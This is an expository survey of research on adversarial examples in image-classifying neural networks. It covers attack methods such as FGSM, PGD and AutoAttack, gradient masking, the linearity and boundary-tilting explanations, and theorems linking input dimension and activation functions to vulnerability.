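# Whether a neural network's architecture causes its adversarial vulnerability, and whether a new activation function or distillation can remove it

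## What adversarial examples are and what it means to blame the architecture

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. For example, changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts that a person would not notice can make a neural network classify a cat as a truck. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. Many explanations and defences have followed, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist and no strong defence that works universally.

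One explanation for adversarial vulnerability is the network's architecture, meaning everything the designer fixes before training: the layers, their connections and sizes, the normalisation and the activation function. If so, a better design could remove the vulnerability, and a new activation function alone might be enough. Testing this explanation requires a way to measure vulnerability and a clear definition of what it means for the architecture to cause it.

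### The perturbation budget

With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the cat with a truck. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one.

CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The most common budget for these images, 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, lets the attacker raise or lower every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly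 under attack, is 0% at this budget.

A robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. Shifting all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that researchers often use for the same images.

### How the gradient guides an attack

A neural network is a chain of layers. In a basic layer, each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the whole chain would only compute weighted sums of its inputs, which a single layer could do.

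The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training uses a loss that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is that probability. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

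An attacker also uses backpropagation, but holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one number per pixel value, showing whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. The individual effects can be tiny and still add up. If each unit of change to a pixel value altered the loss by 0.01 on average, changing one value by 8/255 would barely affect the loss, but changing all 3,072 values by that amount, each in the harmful direction, would raise it by nearly 1.

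### The standard attacks and the standard defence

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes this step once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, deriving it from their view that networks behave too much like linear functions. The altered input is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign because, if the loss is approximated as linear, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget increases the loss most by moving every input value as far as the budget allows. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

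Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget and moves a little in the direction that raises the loss. Because the gradient changes from place to place, PGD recomputes it before each further step. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the method projects the image back into it, which for an ℓ∞ budget means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a hardened CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget.

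*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for testing different defences in the same way. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on ratios between logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses the model's output scores instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 models the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

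Adversarial training is the standard defence. Each training step attacks the current network and then trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a min-max problem, in which training seeks the weights that minimise the average loss when an attacker makes the permitted change to each image that maximises the loss on that image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM to choose these changes, which cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when larger changes were permitted, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD, so they trained against PGD.

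### Why a failed attack proves little

A network is robust at an image if it classifies every permitted variant of that image correctly. One misclassified variant is enough to show that the network is not robust there, but an attack can fail to find one that exists. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The bound can be very loose. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues tested the same hardened network against three versions of a seven-step PGD attack. Its accuracy was 50.0% when the attack was computed on the network itself. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy and relied on transfer, meaning that an example made against one model also fools another. It rose to 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on clean images.

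An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, in which the model gives attacks uninformative gradients although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Croce and Hein show how easily this happens. When the network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is multiplied by a number close to zero, and the computer's limited precision rounds the result to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, but it does not change the ranking of the classes, so the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. One network in their study kept 79.67% accuracy under the PGD variant that uses cross-entropy and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack, and dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective. Another kept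 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the attack based on logit ratios.

This matters for claims about activation functions because a new one may change the gradients without moving the adversarial examples any further from the original inputs, and some designs have done this deliberately.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs for the particular defence under test. If one layer has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that layer when computing gradients. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used well-known techniques to circumvent thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already withstood adaptive attacks by their own inventors. The paper concluded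 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. AutoAttack is thus a minimum test for a new architecture, since an attack built for that design may still succeed even if AutoAttack fails.

### Three claims about architecture

"The architecture causes the vulnerability" can mean that architecture alone produces it, that architecture affects how severe it is, or that changing the architecture can remove it. These claims are logically separate, but people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

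If architecture alone produces the vulnerability, then every accurate network of a given design must be fragile, whatever its data and training. Establishing this would take a proof that covers all the weight settings with which the design classifies well, and a single accurate and robust network of that design would refute it. Goodfellow and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt the claim for deep networks in general. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer, unlike a linear classifier, can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes, including functions that stay constant in a small region around each training image. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, so a given design might still reliably end up fragile under ordinary training. Experiments that train one design in several ways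 can test this weaker claim. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues is a wide residual network, the same broad family as the ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy, and a network from their work keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training accounts for a large part of that difference, though 44% is still far from robust.

A much weaker claim is that architecture changes the degree of vulnerability. The natural way to test this is to change one component while keeping the data, training and attack the same, then compare the results. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared four whole networks instead of single components. They measured how large a change it took to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. On food photographs at 400 × 400 pixels, the adversarially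 trained ResNet-50 required about 20 times as large a mean squared change as EfficientNetV2. But when the task was to identify which AI system had generated a picture, EfficientNetV2 required about seven times as large a change as ResNet-50. Architecture made a difference in both cases, but neither network was more robust in general. Because the two networks differ in many parts at once, the comparison cannot show which part mattered.

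The strongest practical claim is that a change of architecture can remove the vulnerability, and it needs the strongest evidence. Higher robust accuracy supports only the claim about degree. Showing removal would require a redesigned network that loses almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks or, better, a proof for each image that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof and are classified correctly. The network must also stay accurate on clean images, since a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless. This happened when Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, and the networks came to predict one fixed class for every image.

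A successful redesign would not prove that the original architecture caused the vulnerability. Even if ordinary networks are vulnerable because of their data, a network designed so that small changes to its input cannot change its output much might still resist attack. And even if the architecture is the cause, there may be no remedy, because the network might need the property responsible in order to learn at all.

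### The rival causes

The simplest alternative explanation is the training objective. Standard training minimises the loss on the training images and does not constrain the network's output on images close to them. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that any resistance to adversarial examples has to come from the training procedure. If the objective is to blame, changing it should make the same architecture robust, which is the aim of adversarial training.

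The vulnerability may instead come from the data. A training set can contain patterns that predict the class well but people do not notice, and a network that relies on them will be accurate but easy to fool. The training set may also be too small, since learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an ordinary one. Researchers can test either idea by changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed.

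The third rival explanation is input dimension, the count of numbers in each input. A designer sets it before training, but mostly because the task demands it. An attacker who can alter more pixel values can add together more small effects. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension (2018)* proves that, for common networks before training, vulnerability to small changes grows with the square root of the input dimension, almost independently of the architecture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues experimented with 192 trained networks. Raising the resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 cut the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust networks by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on the AI-generated pictures.

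That result depends on the measure. Mean squared change averages over pixel values, and the larger images have 39 times as many. In total Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the change needed more than doubles on the food photographs. Higher resolution therefore made the attack less visible at each pixel but didn't bring the adversarial examples closer to the originals in ℓ2 distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or properties of the networks.

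The causes may also work together. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested candidate causes in controlled experiments and identified three major ones: the linearity of the model, the constraint that its class probabilities sum to one, and the geometry of the categories. The first two are design choices, while the geometry comes largely from the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. That would depend on both the width of the layers and how many features in the data are useful to learn.

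Distillation counts as a change to training. It trains a second network, the student, on the output probabilities of a first network, the teacher, instead of plain class labels. Defensive distillation gives both networks the same layers and activation functions, so only the student's training targets differ. It also softens the teacher's probabilities so that they are less concentrated on one class. It was proposed as a defense that needs no adversarial examples during training, so it is natural to consider it alongside new activation functions. But if it did make networks robust, that would count against the claim that architecture alone produces the vulnerability, because the architecture would not have changed.

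## The claim that networks are too linear

The first guess about adversarial examples was that they are rare quirks of very complicated functions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested that they occupy tiny "pockets" in the space of possible images, and compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes. In the same way, an ordinary test image would almost never fall into a pocket, but every image would have one nearby.

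They also called a network's output a highly nonlinear function of its input, but did not say that the nonlinearity produced the pockets. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, speculation had settled by 2014 on "extreme nonlinearity" as the cause. The link is easy to see, since a function has to bend very sharply to change its output so often over such short distances.

One of the 2013 results fitted this idea poorly. Szegedy and colleagues had also attacked softmax regression, a linear classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class and has no hidden layers. On MNIST, an average root-mean-square change of 0.062 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Two networks with hidden layers of sigmoid units, which squeeze each sum into the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, needed 0.058 and 0.065. The linear model had a higher test error, 7.4% against about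 1.6%, but it was about as easy to fool as the networks even though it has no sharp bends.

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reversed the explanation. In their view, networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier computes a score w·x by multiplying each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding the results. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the score moves by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, so no pixel can move the score by more than ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that limit at every pixel by choosing ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). If the image has n pixels and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn.

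An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.25. Each pixel then moves the score by only 0.025, but together they move it by 784 × 0.025 = 19.6. In a two-class model that turns the score into a probability with a sigmoid, this multiplies the odds by more than 300 million.

Random noise of the same size moves the score far less. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel, so the score typically moves by 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. The aligned change moves it √n = 28 times as far, which is why a classifier can perform well on noisy images and still fail under an attack that changes each pixel no more than the noise does.

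The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Applying it to a deep network also requires assuming that the network is almost linear over a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers had more or less ensured this. A ReLU network is exactly linear wherever no unit switches on or off. A maxout unit, which returns the largest of several weighted sums, is also piecewise linear. Designers favour such units because they are easy to train, and for the same reason they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly on the nearly straight middle of the curve.

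"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the linearity hypothesis on a maxout network by moving one image further and further in the direction chosen by FGSM, its single-step attack. The logits changed along visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances. If adversarial examples sat in isolated pockets, the answer should have switched back and forth between right and wrong.

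### The first measurements

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25 against softmax regression, the maxout network, and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The units in an RBF network compute the input's distance from a point instead of a weighted sum.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
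| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The linear explanation predicts this ranking, but the attack is biased towards that result. FGSM treats the loss as linear, so it works best on linear models and less well on nonlinear ones. The first two error rates come from adversarial examples that the attack found, so they show that those models are fragile, but the 55.4% is only a lower bound on the RBF network's error.

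Two further experiments are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are quirks of individual networks. Averaging the outputs of many networks should remove such quirks, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against it. A maxout network trained on images with random changes of ±ε at each pixel still had an FGSM error of 86.2%. The arithmetic above explains the second result, since random changes mostly cancel and rarely resemble the aligned change.

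### Units that respond to distance

In its simplest form, an RBF unit computes exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where μ is a point called the centre, ‖x − μ‖ is the Euclidean distance from the input to the centre, and β sets how quickly the output falls with distance. The output is 1 at the centre and close to 0 far from it. A linear unit's output instead keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the weights, even in regions with no training data.

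Small changes add up in an RBF unit too. Moving all 784 pixels away from the centre by 0.25 adds at least 784 × 0.25² = 49 to the squared distance. With β = 0.1, that cuts the unit's output to less than 1% of its previous value. The attack therefore mostly pushes the image into a region where no unit responds strongly. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, the RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on clean images and 1.2% on the altered images it got wrong.

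They called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples in the sense that the networks have low confidence when they are fooled. But the network still misclassified more than half of the images, and all of these count as failures in robust accuracy. Low confidence helps only if the system can decline to answer and something else can take over. Even then, an attacker who only wants to stop the system from recognising an object has succeeded.

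Another reason to doubt that RBF units protect the predicted class is geometrical. If all the units have the same β, the network picks the class whose centre is nearest. The points equally far from two centres form a flat boundary, as in a linear classifier. Such a network can make the same decisions as a linear model, and so have the same adversarial examples, differing only in its confidence. Units with different values of β, or with separate scales for different pixels, produce curved boundaries, but these may still be close to the inputs.

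The RBF network's advantage was clearest on images that belonged to no class. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the models 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network failed on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. Replacing the maxout network's softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class reduced its failures to 68%, so the design of the output layer also mattered here.

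### Training against resistance

A single layer of RBF units is too simple for most tasks, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep RBF networks and other deep models with quadratic units. Every model that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data. They concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb, though better training methods might avoid this trade-off.

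De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, took up that suggestion. His units resemble RBF units but measure distance by the single input that differs most from the centre, after scaling each input separately. Each unit's output therefore depends on one input at a time, so many small changes can't add up within a unit. A ReLU unit's sensitivity to an ℓ∞ attack is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, whereas the sensitivity of de Alfaro's unit depends only on its largest scaling factor, however many inputs it has.

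He also explained why such networks are hard to train. Far from its centre the unit's response is almost flat, so the gradient hardly indicates which way to move the centre. If the scaled squared distance z is 10, the derivative of exp(−z) is about 0.00005 in size. During training de Alfaro replaced it with a made-up derivative of size 1/√(1 + z), which is about 0.3 there. He also let the training signal reach inputs whose difference was close to the largest, instead of only the input with the largest difference. These "pseudogradients" raised the accuracy of networks with three hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST from about 86% to about 97%, a little below the 98.6% of a comparable ReLU network.

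The difficulty of training was thus partly due to the method. It is much less clear that the trained networks were robust. At ε = 0.3, de Alfaro's network kept 94.9% accuracy under FGSM and 93.3% under PGD with 20 random restarts, while the ReLU network kept 2.0% and 67.4%. PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet it reduced the ReLU network's accuracy far less than FGSM did. An iterated version of FGSM cut that network's accuracy to 0.06%, so nearly every image had an adversarial example within the ε limit, and de Alfaro's PGD missed about two thirds of them. Because this PGD attack failed so often on an ordinary network, the 93.3% is weak evidence that de Alfaro's network was robust.

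De Alfaro thought FGSM failed on his network because the gradient near ordinary inputs gives little information about where adversarial examples lie, which is gradient masking. Gradient masking also weakens the case for a trade-off between ease of training and robustness. Flat regions that hinder training will also hinder a gradient-based attack, whether or not adversarial examples exist, so a model can look robust simply because it is hard to optimise. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues are further evidence against a strict trade-off, since they gained some real resistance while using the same easily trained components as fragile networks.

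Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, avoided most of the training problem by using RBF units only in the output layer. An ordinary convolutional network with ReLU units reduced each image to ten features, and the output layer measured their distance to each class. The loss pulled an image towards its own class and pushed it at least a fixed margin away from the others. The best version classified 99.23% of MNIST test images correctly, slightly more than the same network with a softmax output. The network could also reject an image too far from every class. The researchers set the rejection threshold so that accuracy on clean images fell to 98% or 95%.

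They then tried to turn each of 100 test images into each of the nine wrong digits. Against one version with 98% accuracy, FGSM succeeded for an average of 0.97 of the nine digits per image, while an attack that repeated the gradient step succeeded for 4.86. Testing with a single-step attack alone would have made this design look much more robust than it was. Adding random noise to the training images reduced the repeated attack's average to 0.96, so training also mattered a great deal.

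Habib Zadeh and colleagues also used L-BFGS, the slower optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used to find the first adversarial examples. It could often make the network classify an image as the target digit. On the same version of the RBF network, it needed a root-mean-square change of 0.073 per pixel, compared with 0.049 on the ordinary network. The RBF network's advantage was much smaller when measured by the largest change to any one pixel, which was 0.347 against 0.305. Some of the altered images had begun to look like the target digit, so not all of them should count as adversarial. Even so, the results support the claim that the RBF network is more resistant, though far from immune, on a small sample and with the attacks at their default settings.

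PGD, which repeats the gradient step, can also miss adversarial examples. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) measured how often PGD, from a single random start, found an adversarial example for MNIST images known to have one within the budget ε. PGD did very well when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. A network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the budget can therefore look robust under PGD.

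### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When an adversarial example transfers, the second network often gives the same wrong answer as the first. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that neither extreme nonlinearity nor overfitting could easily explain this. But if networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, their weights should point in similar directions, and the same changes to an input should cause errors in all of them.

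To test this, they made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to the two shallow models. Softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap was because the RBF network was wrong less often. Among the examples that each shallow model also got wrong, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

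The 84.6% agreement rate is good evidence that the deep network's mistakes have a large linear component. But the RBF network's 54.3% is well above the 11% expected if it picked evenly among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network is partly linear too, which is plausible given how flat its boundaries can be. The models may instead agree because they all learned from the same digits, some of which resemble each other. A damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0 to almost any classifier. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary the training data.

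Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained a sigmoid network of the same design on each half. Adversarial examples made with the smallest change that fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged each change to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, keeping its direction, the figure rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors on 2.7% of the images. So the directions transferred between networks that had no training images in common, as they should if the linear explanation is right, but the networks differed in how large the change had to be.

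### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016) rejected the linear explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Their first objection was that the εmn argument accounts for the change in the score but not the score itself. Suppose a digit has 100 inked pixels with value 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1. Its score is 10, and the attack above changes it by 19.6. Doubling the height and width of the image raises the change to 78.4 but also raises the score to 40, so the attack is no more effective in relative terms.

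They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The error on clean images was 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test images took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the attack harder to see.

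Enlarging an image is the most favourable case for the objection because it mostly duplicates information the image already has. The score grows as fast as the attack's effect only if the added pixels change it in a consistent direction. If their contributions partly cancel, the score grows more slowly than εmn, and the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues applies again. The dispute therefore depends on how the useful signal is spread over the pixels, which is a property of the data as much as of the model.

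Their second objection was a counterexample with two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM separated the classes perfectly, giving the left half almost no weight. To change the SVM's classification, an attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey, and continuing in the same direction produces a genuine member of the other class. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it has no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial, but one case is enough to refute the claim that linearity in high dimensions always produces adversarial examples. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that linear models often have them.

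They blamed the position of the boundary instead of linearity. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images and hardly vary in some directions. Suppose that two classes are centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and that the second coordinate is always close to zero. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both separate the classes, because x₂ contributes almost nothing on real data. An attacker must change x₁ by 1 to reach the first classifier's boundary but can reach the second's by changing x₂ by only 0.1, because the second boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data.

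Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. A large tilt need not affect accuracy. In one calculation, the data followed a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the classification of only 0.2% of the points. If those angles were measured from the line between the class averages, the same change would bring the boundary about six times closer to the averages.

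The tilt depended on regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. On the 3s and 7s, strong regularisation gave a tilt of about 4 degrees, and the attack had to make changes that looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Weak regularisation gave a tilt of about 83 degrees. Training error approached zero, test error rose, and a faint noise-like pattern was enough to fool the classifier, much like the patterns that fool deep networks on photographs. The architecture was the same linear model throughout, so whether its adversarial examples were weak or strong depended only on training here.

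Tanay and Griffin hypothesized, based on the resemblance, that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which counts somewhat against this hypothesis, because overfitting to one half would not obviously mislead a network trained on the other.

The remedy, regularisation, is also hard to extend to deep networks. It worked only when it acted directly on pixel values. After a common preprocessing step that rescales every direction to the same variance, an SVM tuned for the best accuracy misclassified only 1.5% of clean images, yet a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could flip its classification. A deep network's later layers also work on transformed features, and Tanay and Griffin did not know how to regularise such a network effectively, or whether it was possible.

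*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt of a network's decision boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary. If so, adversarial training makes the network more robust by moving the boundary away from the data, without a change to the architecture.

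## What has been proved about architecture and fragility

Experiments like these test particular networks, and another network of the same design might behave differently. A proof can cover every network of a given design, but it holds only under its assumptions. The theorems about untrained networks, whose weights are random, cover many architectures, while the main theorems about trained networks are limited to networks with one hidden layer trained on idealised data.

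### Why larger inputs make untrained networks more fragile

Small changes to a unit's d inputs can change their weighted sum by an amount that grows with about the square root of d. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the effect grows in proportion to d, which holds if the weights keep the same average size as the image grows, but in practice the weights shrink. Designers choose the initial weights so that a unit's output has about the same spread however many inputs it has. A sum of d random terms has d times the variance of one term, so each weight needs a variance of about 1/d, or a typical size of 1/√d. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction then changes the sum by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

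*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* extends this calculation to deep networks. For a small ε, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so estimating the increase requires the typical size of one entry. The gradient of a logit with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that input to the logit, each passing through one unit in every hidden layer. A path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is off.

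In a network with d inputs and two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units, n₁n₂ paths lead from each input to a given logit. The usual initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by its unit's number of inputs. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU being off half the time. The expected square of one path's contribution is therefore about 1/(d·n₁·n₂). Because different paths are uncorrelated, the expected square of their sum is the sum of their expected squares, n₁n₂ × 1/(d·n₁·n₂) = 1/d.

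The widths of the hidden layers cancel. Depth cancels too, because an extra layer would multiply the number of paths and shrink each path's expected square by the same factor. Each entry of the gradient therefore has a typical size of 1/√d regardless of the number of hidden layers or their widths, and the sizes of all d entries add up to √d. This sum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 443 for a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, so the same change per pixel raises the loss eight times as much in the larger image.

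This growth depends on holding the change per pixel fixed, because the same change per pixel has a greater ℓ2 length when there are more pixels. The ℓ2 length of a logit's gradient does not depend on d, so a change of a given ℓ2 length moves the logit about as far in a large image as in a small one. This agrees with the ℓ2 measurements of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

The proof covers ReLU networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers. It assumes that each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights, which is a good approximation before training. It does not cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged and are standard in modern image networks. The same principles should apply to them, though.

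Average pooling is an exception to the rule. An average-pooling layer replaces a block of a values with their mean, so its weights are 1/a instead of random numbers of size about 1/√a, and the gradient shrinks by a factor of √a. If a network reduced each image to a single value per channel by averaging alone, its vulnerability before training would not depend on d. The researchers tested this by training 20 CIFAR-10 networks with average pooling, 20 with max pooling and 20 with strided convolutions, which shrink the image by skipping positions. All three designs had almost the same accuracy. The networks with average pooling were more robust than the others, but less robust than the theorem predicted, because their gradients grew about tenfold during training.

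The researchers tested by experiment whether the √d rule still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values and the networks' vulnerability both still grew in proportion to √d. Adversarial training with PGD reduced this growth and, when strong enough, eliminated it, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall.

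Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, by contrast, became no easier to fool on enlarged images. The results may differ because their classifier was a support vector machine, which is trained to leave a wide gap between the classes, while ordinary network training has no explicit term that favors a wide gap. If that is right, a high input dimension makes networks fragile by default, and the training method determines whether they stay fragile.

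In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, the gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images, and the gap between them widened with √d. This is some evidence that training leaves the initial fragility in place away from the training data, where the paper suggests networks may return to something like their initial behaviour.

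### Changing the answer of a random network

An attack can raise a network's loss without changing its answer, since scaling up the logits changes the loss but not the decision. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that a small change to the input can change the answer.

Their simplest network has one hidden layer of m units and computes f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where σ is the activation function and the sign of f gives the class. The input x is any fixed vector with d entries and Euclidean length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d in the first layer and 1/m in the second. The attacker changes x by a single gradient step, to lower f if it is positive or raise it if it is negative.

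As d and m grow, the probability that this step changes the sign of f approaches 1, while the length of the step becomes negligible compared with the length of x. This is because f(x) and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1, so a step a few units long should move f past zero, while x has length √d. A step of length 3, if that is enough, is about 5% of the length of x when d = 3,072 and 0.7% when d = 196,608.

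The difficult part of the proof is showing that f keeps changing at about the same rate along the whole step. Earlier proofs showed that random networks are nearly linear in every direction around x, but they required limits on layer width. Montanari and Wu show only that f is nearly linear along the gradient, and their result holds however fast the width grows.

The conditions on the activation function are very weak. It must be continuous and not constant. Its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere, and must grow no faster than a polynomial. ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and powers of ReLU all meet these conditions. Replacing one of these functions with another therefore cannot remove the vulnerability in a wide, untrained network with high-dimensional inputs. The theorem does not cover RBF units because they do not use weighted sums.

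The scale of the inputs also matters. Suppose the activation is max(0, z − 1), which is zero unless the weighted sum z exceeds 1. If the inputs are much shorter than √d, almost every sum falls below that threshold, and a small change to the input has no effect. But the network's output then depends on almost nothing in the input, so its stability is useless.

Montanari and Wu extend the theorem to any fixed number of fully connected layers, which may have different activation functions, provided that every hidden layer becomes wide as d grows. Their bound on the step size becomes weak when the depth is exponentially large in d. Earlier work had found a random network of that depth on which the attack fails, but only because the network's output is nearly constant.

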